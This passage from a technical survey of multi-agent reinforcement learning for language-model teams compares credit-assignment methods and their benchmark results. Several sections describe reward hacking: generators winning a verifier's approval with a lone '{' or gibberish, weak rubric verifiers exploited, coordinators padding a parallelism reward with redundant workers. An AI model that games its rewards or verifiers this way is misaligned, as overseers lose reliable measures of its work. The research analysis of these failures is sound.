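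There is good evidence that the agents learned to use the discussion, because training barely changed accuracy without it. Given only the question, the model trained for the third turn scored 61.1% on GSM8K, and the untrained model scored 60.9%. When Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to imitate 1,280 of its best discussions, accuracy at the third turn fell by 11.4 points. Supervised fine-tuning alone added little to MALT's three-role system. These comparisons show that training improves a debate, but none includes a model trained with the same reinforcement learning to answer alone.

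### MAGRPO: one advantage for the team

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the team as one cooperative decision problem in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Each agent sees only its own prompt and history, but all receive the same reward. This setup is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). They chose a shared reward over individual ones because independently trained agents face partners that keep changing, and because badly divided rewards can lead the agents to settle for a worse joint result.

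Their algorithm, MAGRPO, runs the team $G$ times on a task. For run $g$, let $R_t^{(g)}$ be the sum of the joint rewards from turn $t$ to the end. Every agent's text at that turn gets the advantage

$$\hat A_t^{(g)}=R_t^{(g)}-\frac1G\sum_{h=1}^{G}R_t^{(h)}.$$

The algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation or limit the size of the update. In a single-turn task, each agent gets the same prompt in all $G$ runs, so the comparison is fair. In later turns, the histories differ between runs, which causes the same mismatch as in the verifier example.

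In the coding experiments, two Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion parameters write a program together without communicating. One writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. The reward checks structure, syntax and test results, and adds a bonus when the main function makes proper use of the helper. Liu and colleagues compared the team with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, both untrained and trained with GRPO. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own selection of problems that divide naturally into two functions. These are the percentages of tests passed:

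| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Single 7B model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained 3B models, no communication | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training clearly improves the pair, by 19 and 31 points in the single-turn setting. Untrained partners fail at this kind of task because the model writing the main function has to predict what the helper will do. It is less clear whether the pair beats the trained single model. The pair scores lower on HumanEval in the single-turn setting, and the multi-turn version also receives error reports from a syntax checker and from running the code, which the single model doesn't get. Many of the reported pass rates are multiples of 1/31 or 1/16, which would fit tests of 31 and 16 problems. On a test of 16 problems, one problem changes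 the pass rate by more than 6 points.

The pair and the trained single model use more similar amounts of computation at answer time than the systems in most such comparisons. In one turn on HumanEval, the pair takes 1.5 seconds at 190 tokens per second, or about 285 tokens, and the single model takes 1.6 seconds at 72 tokens per second, or about 115 tokens. Each 3-billion-parameter model in the pair does less than half as much computation per token as the single model, so the totals are similar if the pair's speed counts both models' output.

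Liu and colleagues also trained two Qwen3-1.7B models to write summaries and introductions. On summaries, the pair scored 94.5% of the maximum reward and was three times as fast as a single untrained model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 36.7%. However, the reward measures length ratios, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words, so the result shows that two models can learn to coordinate on these measures, but not that their summaries are better.

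### AT-GRPO: comparing texts with the same prompt

*Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published at ICLR 2026 as *Stronger-MAS*, introduced AT-GRPO, which groups candidates by agent and turn (the "AT" in its name). It branches at every turn to restore GRPO's condition that all candidates in a group share a prompt. Each agent writes four candidates from the same prompt. The system scores them, calculates their advantages within that group, and continues the rollout with the highest-scoring one.

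MALT also branches, but it follows every branch to the end, which takes a lot of computation when there are several turns. AT-GRPO avoids this by scoring each candidate immediately. The score adds a team reward to a local reward for the agent's own subtask. In coding, for example, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. However, a candidate gets no credit for benefits that appear only in later turns. And because training always continues from the best of four candidates, agents train on better histories than they will encounter in use, where no reference answer is available to choose between candidates.

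Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, with the models' extended thinking mode turned off. The teams had two agents and up to four turns. A coder worked with a tester, a reasoner with an agent that used a calculator or Python, and a planner with an agent that called tools. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Task | Single model | Single model, GRPO | Prompted roles | AT-GRPO, shared weights | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
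|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4×4) | 48.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (finding a route) | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Joint training greatly improves performance on puzzles, raising the prompted team's score on Sokoban from 16% to at least 96%. Its gains on coding and mathematics are uneven. Scores on AIME 2024 rise by up to 20 points over prompted roles, though the benchmark has only 30 problems. Scores on OlympiadBench hardly change.

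An experiment on Plan-Path provides the most direct evidence that the roles need to train together. Using the smaller model, Zhao and colleagues trained the two agents separately and then combined them, and the pair solved 16% of the problems. Agents trained together solved 96%. When the researchers swapped the jointly trained agents' roles, success fell to 6%, which shows that they had specialised.

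It is harder to tell how much of the team's lead over a single model comes from cooperation. In the puzzles, the single model writes a plan directly, while the team can run code. Zhao and colleagues report that the tool agent learned to write standard search algorithms, which can solve small grids exactly, and that the planner learned to check and correct the results. Access to tools may explain much of the team's lead, but not the gap between joint and separate training. In coding and mathematics, the single model gets one turn and the team gets up to four, so computation at answer time was not matched.

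### SAT: updating one agent at a time

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), short for sequential agent tuning, addresses the moving target by updating the agents one after another. The agents have no assigned roles. Each stage begins with rollouts from the current team. Training then updates one agent, with a cap $\delta_i$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between agent $i$'s new policy and its previous one. The next agent learns from the same rollouts, reweighted to reflect the agents that have already changed. If an updated agent is now half as likely to write what it wrote in some rollout, that step counts half as much. No weight can exceed 1, which limits noise.

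In the dollars-and-cents example, this would help if some of the generator's drafts already gave the amount in dollars. After the generator's update, the refiner's training would give less weight to drafts that gave it in cents. But if every draft was in cents, reweighting couldn't supply examples in dollars.

Xie and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a whole stage changes the team's expected total reward $J$:

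$$J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{old}}\ \ge\ \sum_i L_i-\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{\delta_i}{2}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\zeta_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the gain from agent $i$'s update, estimated on the situations the team encountered before that update. The next term is a penalty that accounts for the update changing which situations the team encounters. $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The last term covers bias in the estimated advantages, including from limiting the weights to 1. The result holds for any order of updates.

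The "monotonic improvement guarantees" in the paper's title mean that no stage makes the team worse, but the formula guarantees this only when the gains exceed the penalties, which is hard to achieve. A capped update can shift only a limited amount of probability, so apart from estimation error, the gain $L_i$ is at most $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta_i}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty for the same update is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum, or nine times when $\gamma=0.9$. The guaranteed improvement can therefore be positive only if $\gamma$ is below 0.5, whereas practical systems usually discount later rewards little or not at all. Smaller steps don't help, because the maximum gain and the penalty shrink at the same rate. Xie and colleagues report violations of monotonic improvement in 2.7% of cases in the first stage for their basic team.

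The paper's main empirical claim is that a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models beats Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The team's scores are 86.3% and 76.7% in the results table, but 70.3% and 63.4% in the text, which are the scores the table lists for a team of Llama models. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% and 72.9%, so the claim holds only if the higher scores are correct.

Another table supports the lower AIME scores. It lists the Qwen team's average over the two AIME tests and a test of asking useful questions as 56.5. The lower AIME scores average 56.5 when combined with the Llama team's 35.9% on the question-asking test, while the higher set averages 69.4. The claim to have beaten the larger model is therefore doubtful.

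If the lower figures are right, the team still scores far higher than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which scored 39.1% and 27.9%. The team has about half the parameters of a fine-tuned debate team of three such models with a judge, and roughly equals its scores of 71.1% and 61.7%. The comparison with the single model isn't matched for computation.

SAT also lets developers replace one agent with a stronger model, after making the new model behave more like the old one. Replacing two of the three agents with 8-billion-parameter models raised the average from 56.5 to 66.9. Training the same mixture from scratch gave 66.5. Training continued after the replacement, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of the replacement alone.

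### Dr. MAS: a baseline for each role

In Dr. MAS, Feng and colleagues correct a different fault in plain GRPO, which arises when some roles act more often than others. GRPO calculates one mean $\mu$ and one standard deviation $\sigma$ from the rollouts' rewards. A role that acts mostly in successful rollouts, or mostly in failed ones, sees a different distribution of rewards. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation for role $k$, counting each rollout's reward once for every text the role wrote in it. The average squared advantage of that role's texts is then

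$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_k\big[(R-\mu)^2\big]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

A text's gradient is its advantage times its score, the derivative of its log-probability. A role's average squared gradient size is therefore the average squared advantage times the average squared score size, plus a correction if score size is correlated with the reward. Feng and colleagues report that the correction is usually small.

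Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds. Then $\mu=1/8=0.125$ and $\sigma^2=0.125\times0.875\approx0.109$. A search role acts three times in the successful rollout, once in one failed rollout, and never in the others. Its four texts have rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, so $\mu_k=0.75$ and $\sigma_k^2=0.1875$. The factor is

$$\frac{0.1875+(0.75-0.125)^2}{0.109}\approx5.3.$$

The three texts from the successful rollout each get an advantage of +2.65, and the one from the failed rollout gets −0.38. The typical gradient is therefore about $\sqrt{5.3}\approx2.3$ times as large as it would be if the role acted once in every rollout. Almost the whole update makes the search role more likely to repeat what it happened to write in one lucky rollout.

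Dr. MAS replaces the shared statistics with the role's own:

$$A_k=\frac{R-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The factor becomes $\sigma_k^2/\sigma_k^2=1$. In the example, the successful texts now get +0.58 each and the failed one gets −1.73, which add up to zero.

This remedy has limits. If every role acts exactly once in each rollout, as in a fixed sequence of generator, verifier and refiner, all roles have the same mean and standard deviation, and Dr. MAS is identical to plain GRPO. If a role acts only in successful rollouts, all its rewards are equal and it learns nothing from that question. Dr. MAS also still compares texts written for different prompts, which AT-GRPO avoids, so it controls the size of a role's updates but doesn't make the comparisons between its texts fairer.

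#### Results on mathematics and search

Feng and colleagues tested two workflows. In mathematics, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt. In search, a verifier calls a search agent if the team needs more information, or an agent that writes the answer if it has enough. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks or seven question-answering benchmarks, with 16 samples per question.

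| Task and model | Single agent, GRPO | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, Dr. MAS | Separate weights, GRPO | Separate weights, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

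Dr. MAS beats plain GRPO in all eight comparisons of the same workflow. That is good evidence for the normalisation, although Feng and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

The difference is most striking in search with Qwen2.5-7B and separate weights. Under plain GRPO, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became NaN. The team learned not to call the search agent, and accuracy fell to 28.0%, compared with 43.8% under Dr. MAS. Replacing only the shared mean with each role's own gave 39.1%, and replacing only the shared standard deviation gave 42.9%, so most of the benefit in this case came from the standard deviation.

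This failure also accounts for most of the headline 15.2% improvement on search. That figure is relative, and the average gain is about 5 percentage points. Without the failed case, the gains are between 1 and 2.4 points. Dr. MAS is therefore more valuable for preventing collapse than for improving training that is already stable.

#### Shared or separate weights

Dr. MAS does better with separate weights than with shared weights on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model and in both search experiments, though by only 0.2 points in one search experiment. On mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model, shared weights lead by 1.6 points, largely because of AIME 2024, where they score 54.8% and separate weights score 44.6%. On the same test and model size, AT-GRPO, which uses a different workflow, scores higher with separate weights (57.0%) than with shared weights (50.0%).

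Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate weights help when the roles need different skills and shared weights help when their skills overlap. The results for their smaller model fit this pattern. On LiveCodeBench, where one agent writes code and the other writes tests, separate weights scored 24.0% and shared weights 20.9%. On OlympiadBench, where both agents reason about mathematics, shared weights scored 39.6% and separate weights 35.2%. But with the larger model, shared and separate weights scored almost the same on OlympiadBench.

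Separate weights require few extra computing resources in Dr. MAS, because models release their graphics memory when they aren't in use. Training the smaller model on mathematics took about 38 hours with separate weights, compared with 35 with shared weights, on the same four processors. Separate weights also let roles use models of different sizes. On search tasks, a 7-billion-parameter verifier with two 3-billion-parameter partners performed almost as well as three larger models and cut the estimated cost of answering by 41.8%.

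#### Computation at answer time

With Qwen3-4B, the best trained team leads the trained single agent by 5.2 points on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lead on search is 1.7 points. Feng and colleagues do not report matching the computation that the team and the single agent use per answer. In mathematics, each reply is limited to 4,096 tokens. The team can go through two rounds of solver and verifier, so it can write up to four replies, or 16,384 tokens, which is four times the limit for one reply from the single agent. The average difference in tokens is probably smaller, because the verifier may accept the solver's first answer.

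The comparison also does not include a majority vote over several answers from the single agent, or a version in which the model trained alone plays every role, as in the study by Zeng and colleagues. Extra computation could therefore account for some or all of the 5.2 points.

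## Working out which role earned the reward

Most of the online methods above give every role in a rollout the same reward. Suppose a team of generator, verifier and refiner succeeds 60% of the time, but would succeed 58% if the refiner just copied the draft. The refiner adds 2 percentage points, yet it receives the same reward as the generator.

Suppose the refiner corrects a wrong draft in 5% of rollouts and spoils a correct one in 3%. In the other 92%, it doesn't change whether the answer is correct, but it still gets the credit or blame. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but they add noise that obscures the signal from the 8% of rollouts where the refiner made a difference.

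### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would have had if one role had done something unremarkable instead:

$$D_i=R(\text{team})-R(\text{team with role } i\text{'s text replaced by a default})$$

If the refiner's default is to copy the draft, $D$ is +1 when the refiner corrects an error, −1 when it spoils a correct draft and 0 otherwise. $D$ averages 0.02, which is exactly what the refiner adds. The subtracted score doesn't depend on what the refiner wrote, so it acts as a baseline. The average squared size of the signal is 0.08 with this baseline, compared with 0.24 when the mean reward is subtracted instead.

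Using copying as the refiner's default takes little extra computation, because the system only has to grade the draft. Replacing the verifier's critique with an empty one means running the refiner again, and replacing the generator's draft means running both later roles again. Computing all three difference rewards therefore at least doubles the number of model calls, and since each rerun gives only one random result, it may need to be repeated and averaged. MALT needs a similar amount of extra computation for the values it averages over its tree. This may explain why such methods are rare. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, only one explicitly estimates how the result would change if a single message were different.

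Difference rewards also fail when roles duplicate each other. If the verifier and the refiner would each have caught an error alone, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by averaging a role's effect over every combination of the other roles. With three roles, this requires evaluating eight teams.

### How a role becomes idle

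In ReMA, a 2025 system from Wan and colleagues, a planning agent takes turns with a reasoning agent. The planning agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and the reasoning agent carries out the steps. They share weights, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that after training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or just repeated the planning agent.

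In one case, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The correct answer is 1,260. The planner did the whole calculation itself, accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and got 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank and then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

The researchers measured a step's influence by blocking attention to all of that step's tokens and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH 500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems. Instructions not to give trivial responses narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%.

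The measurements show how much a step influences what follows, which can differ from how useful it is. A misleading step can have a large effect, and a correct confirmation may have almost none. But together with the blank responses, the measurements are good evidence that the reasoning agent had stopped doing its job.

#### The proposed cause

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training objective, which divides each rollout's contribution by its number of turns $T$ so that long conversations don't dominate the update. Suppose two conversations begin identically and both end in a correct answer with an advantage of +1, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces whatever made the conversation short. In the first 20 training steps, rollouts with blank or copied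 responses did have fewer turns than the others.

When both conversations fail, the paper's formula penalises the short one more, although the paper says it does the reverse. With an advantage of −1, the short conversation gets −1/2 per turn and the long one −1/4. Dividing by $T$ thus favours short successes and long failures. This bias can explain idleness if the planner often succeeds alone, but not in general. It also can't explain idleness in a pipeline where every role acts exactly once, because $T$ is then always the same.

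#### The remedy

The researchers' alternative, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It stops dividing by the number of turns.
- It adds a bonus for influence, which it estimates from how the probability of the next step changes when the current step is hidden. To reduce noise without extra rollouts, it averages this over steps with nearly the same meaning in other rollouts. (As printed, the formula has the wrong sign and would reward steps that don't matter. This is presumably a misprint, because both agents' influence rose during training.)
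- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this if hiding the discarded work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

Zhang and colleagues call the influence estimate "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't compare combinations of roles. It also measures a step's effect on the text generated next, whereas a difference reward measures its effect on the score.

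These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Qwen2.5 model | Single agent, GRPO | Prompted roles | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

ReMA scores below the trained single agent at every model size, and Dr. MAMR scores above it. With the largest model, more than half of Dr. MAMR's lead over the single agent comes from two tests with only 30 and 40 problems. Dr. MAMR also had a head start over ReMA because its model was first trained to restart, using SFT on examples that GPT-4o helped create.

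On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter version of Dr. MAMR scored 52.3%, compared with 42.6% for ReMA. When its changes were removed one at a time, Dr. MAMR scored 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% when it still divided by the number of turns, and 45.3% without the influence bonus. Removing that division, the proposed cause of the problem, therefore helped, but the influence bonus helped more.

The researchers also tried having a separate model score each turn, and training collapsed within about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, meaning that the agents learned to exploit the scoring model. However, their formula adds the score to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, not to the advantage. If they implemented it that way, the collapse is weak evidence about whether scoring each turn works.

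### Different rewards for different roles

DAC, the method in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, avoids a shared reward by asking a different question about each role. A searcher collects documents, and a generator either answers from them or abstains because the evidence is insufficient. An external check determines whether the evidence was in fact sufficient. The rewards are:

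| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

With a shared reward, the searcher would get nothing in the second row, even though it did its job, and the generator would get nothing in the last row. In the third row, the searcher's reward depends on the generator, because evidence earns a reward only if the current generator uses it.

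DAC also uses a kind of difference reward over time. After each search, the generator responds to the evidence collected so far, and the search earns the change in the searcher's reward. If the third search finds the missing document, it gets the credit and the first two get none. This requires an extra generator call after every search.

A generator can exploit these rewards by abstaining too often, because recognising poor evidence is easier than answering a hard question. To counter this, DAC sometimes adds irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence, so that the generator learns to answer despite them. Without these added documents, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks fell by 2.6 points with Qwen3-8B.

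Rewarding the searcher instead for correct final answers lowered the average by 1.6 points, and its searches improved more slowly in training. Rewarding it only for sufficient evidence lowered the average by 2.2 points, because searching improved faster than the generator's ability to use the results. The second loss depends heavily on one benchmark with 125 questions. Without that benchmark, the two losses are about 1.5 and 1.2 points. Role-specific rewards therefore seem to help a little.

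They also need a reliable check for each role. DAC counts evidence as sufficient if a document contains the reference answer word for word, which can miss a paraphrase or accept a document that contains those words by coincidence. It is harder to think of an equally simple check for a critique of a mathematical proof.

### The argument against selective credit

In *MRC-MMAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that every role should get the same credit. In their system, a solver uses search tools to answer questions about images, an inspector accepts or rejects the answer, and the solver tries again after a rejection. The reward weights a correct final answer at 0.7, valid formatting at 0.1, and good inspection and correction at 0.2. The sum determines a single advantage for all the text written in the three steps.

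They criticise an alternative called a mask, a rule that updates only the role judged responsible. For example, if the solver was right and the inspector rejected the answer, the mask updates only the inspector. Unlike a baseline, a mask depends on what the roles wrote and how the rollout ended. It removes gradient terms that don't average to zero, so training optimises a different objective.

In the earlier example of a generator with two messages, the refiner succeeds 90% of the time after message A and 40% of the time after B, and the true gradient towards A is 0.125. Suppose both messages are accurate, so a rule attributes every failure to the refiner and the generator is not updated on those failures. With the same baseline as before, the generator's average gradient falls to about 0.044, because the excluded failures contained most of the evidence that A is easier for the refiner to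 use.

Wang and colleagues give similar examples. The solver may give a correct answer with too little evidence for the inspector to verify it, in which case the solver should learn as well. The inspector may also correctly reject an answer but give a reason too vague for the solver to fix the answer.

This argument shows that a mask changes the objective, but not that the new objective is worse. DAC's rewards also differ from the team's success, and they improved DAC's results. Even the 0.2 for inspection and correction changes the objective. The researchers' direct evidence is a pair of training curves, in which their masked version earned less reward and called tools less often. They don't report the masked version's test accuracy.

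Another of their experiments nearly measures each role's contribution. On a test of visual questions, the 7-billion-parameter system scored 51.1% with neither role trained (excluding malformed rollouts), 52.9% with only the inspector trained, 62.2% with only the solver trained and 64.0% with both trained. Training the inspector adds 1.8 points whether or not the solver is trained, and training the solver adds 11.1 points either way. These two gains add up to the total improvement, though Wang and colleagues attribute it to the roles improving in coordination. Most of the gain came from training the solver, even though both roles received the same advantage.

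### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot trained only the coordinator of the agent swarm described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so it did not have to divide credit among roles. The coordinator splits a task into subtasks for up to 100 workers, whose weights stay fixed, and treats their reports like web search results.

Its reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

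The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the coordinator for creating workers. Without it, the coordinator tends to do everything itself, a failure that Kimi's announcement of the model calls "serial collapse". But a coordinator could collect this reward by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. This discourages the coordinator from creating subtasks that the workers can't carry out. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that only the final result counts by the end of training.

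Useless parallel work can look efficient. Suppose a coordinator takes 5 steps and three workers take 10, 12 and 40. The work would take 67 steps if they ran one after another, but it takes 45 with the workers in parallel (the coordinator's 5 plus the longest worker's 40), a speedup of about 1.5. If the coordinator adds ten redundant workers that take 10 steps each, the total rises to 167 steps while the parallel time stays at 45, so the apparent speedup rises to 3.7. Completed subtasks don't fully rule this out, because redundant workers can complete theirs too.

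Moonshot reports that the swarm is up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as coordinators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

#### A comparison of three approaches

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared coordinator-only training with two ways of training the workers as well. All three started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same data. The first way of training the workers gave them the same advantage as the coordinator. In the second, LEAD-RL, a judge model with access to the reference answer labelled each worker's report helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports could receive only positive advantages, and harmful ones only negative. They tested the models on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require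 persistent web search.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Coordinator only | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Both, shared advantage | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

Training with the shared advantage made the workers' reports less helpful than before, as one would expect when bad reports are rewarded in successful rollouts and good ones are penalised in failed rollouts. LEAD-RL's reports received better labels, but this is less surprising because the judge that labelled them also guided its training.

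Its accuracy is only 1.0 point above the starting model and 2.5 points above the shared advantage. If the runs are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.8 points, so either gain could be due to chance. The reduction in steps is much larger. Coordinator-only training did worst here, but this system was smaller than Moonshot's and used a different reward.

LEAD-RL rewards the judge's approval, although Wu and colleagues describe the labels as a filter rather than an additional reward. If a team succeeds or fails by chance, with advantages of +1 and −1 equally often, a report that the judge labels helpful has an average advantage of 0 without the filter and +0.5 with it. Training then reinforces the report even though it had no effect on success, so LEAD-RL's benefit depends on the judge being right.

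### Does a rising team reward show cooperation?

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* tests this in simple computer games, where it is easy to see what each agent does. In one game, two agents cook onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen, each with everything needed to make it. Training raised the team's score from 0.2 to 6.8 soups per episode, but one agent did most of the work. The other chose to wait in 72% of its decisions, and the two never passed each other an item.

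The researchers then ran each trained agent alone. They delivered 4 and 2 soups, so both agents had learned the whole task and neither needed the other. The high team reward had not come from cooperation. The mostly idle agent still helped somewhat, since the team delivered 2.8 more soups than the better agent did alone, which is roughly the idle agent's difference reward.

In another kitchen, neither half had everything needed to make soup, so the agents had to pass ingredients across a counter. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups, and each agent delivered none alone. Because no agent can finish a soup alone in that layout, the solo result was inevitable, and every soup the pair delivered required cooperation.

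Team reward can also understate what agents have learned. In one game, seven agents harvest apples from six patches, and a patch dies if they pick it bare. Training raised the harvest from about 77 apples to 98. The untrained agents destroyed every patch by halfway through the episode, while the trained ones kept about 2.5 patches alive to the end, mostly because some agents waited instead of picking. Whether a waiting agent is doing something useful may therefore depend on the game.

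The same is true of an agent that earns nothing itself. In a third game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Three of the seven trained agents specialised in eating apples and three in cleaning, although nobody had assigned them roles. The cleaners ate no apples, so rewarding each agent for its own harvest would have given them no credit for making the harvest possible.

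## Training a verifier and a generator on each other's outputs

When a problem has a known answer, a program can check whether a verifier judged a solution correctly. Several methods reward the verifier for correct verdicts and use its judgments to train the generator, while MALT rewards a critique for helping the refiner.

Early verifiers learned from the outputs of a generator that had already been trained. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a generator on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They then trained a second model to predict the labels. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

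With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the system chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They did not train the generator on the verifier's scores, so it produced these solutions only by chance.

### Why a fixed verifier loses value

A generator that keeps learning makes different mistakes from the ones its verifier trained on. Suppose 40% of its solutions contain arithmetic slips and another 10% rest on a misreading of the question. A verifier that catches 90% of the slips and 20% of the misreadings catches 76% of all errors. If training reduces the slips to 5% of solutions and leaves the misreadings at 10%, the same verifier catches only 43% of errors, because most of those that remain are misreadings.

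The generator can also learn to exploit the verifier. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a fine-tuned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters as the reward for mathematics training. The verifier had done well on a fixed test set, but the generator learned to get its approval with a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, and training collapsed. Training remained stable with a verifier that had not been fine-tuned and with a rule-based one.

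Exploitation is usually less obvious. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a stronger panel of judges rejected the credit that a weak verifier gave for newly satisfied criteria. On medical questions, the panel rejected about 39% of this credit at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes the generator worse. Let $p$ be the share of answers that a fixed verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, which changes at the rate

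$$(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward improves by 20 points, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48%. Accepted errors can also feed on themselves, because the larger their share of the accepted answers, the more they contribute to the next update.

Retraining the verifier on the generator's latest outputs addresses both problems. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a frozen Claude Haiku judge that gave rising rewards while the generator collapsed onto a narrow template, outside the biomedical domain it was meant to learn. The generator didn't collapse when a Qwen3 judge was trained alongside it. Since the two judges were different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

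### RL Tango

*RL Tango* (2025) trains both roles by reinforcement learning. The generator starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. The generator first learns by SFT to write solutions in marked steps, and the verifier gets 40 warm-up updates. Training then repeats this cycle:

1. The generator writes five solutions to each problem in a batch.
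2. The verifier comments on every step, marks it correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict.
3. The generator updates. It goes through these first three stages three times.
4. The verifier reviews new solutions, several times each, and updates once.

The generator receives an outcome reward of 1 or 0 from the known answer. The verifier's comments add a reward of $+1/K$ for each approved step and $-1/K$ for each rejected one, where $K$ is the number of steps. After normalising the two kinds of reward separately, the method combines their advantages:

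$$A=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{step}}$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early in training. Later, the generator gains less reward from exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict matches the truth, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nobody labels individual steps, so its comments improve only to the extent that better comments lead to better verdicts.

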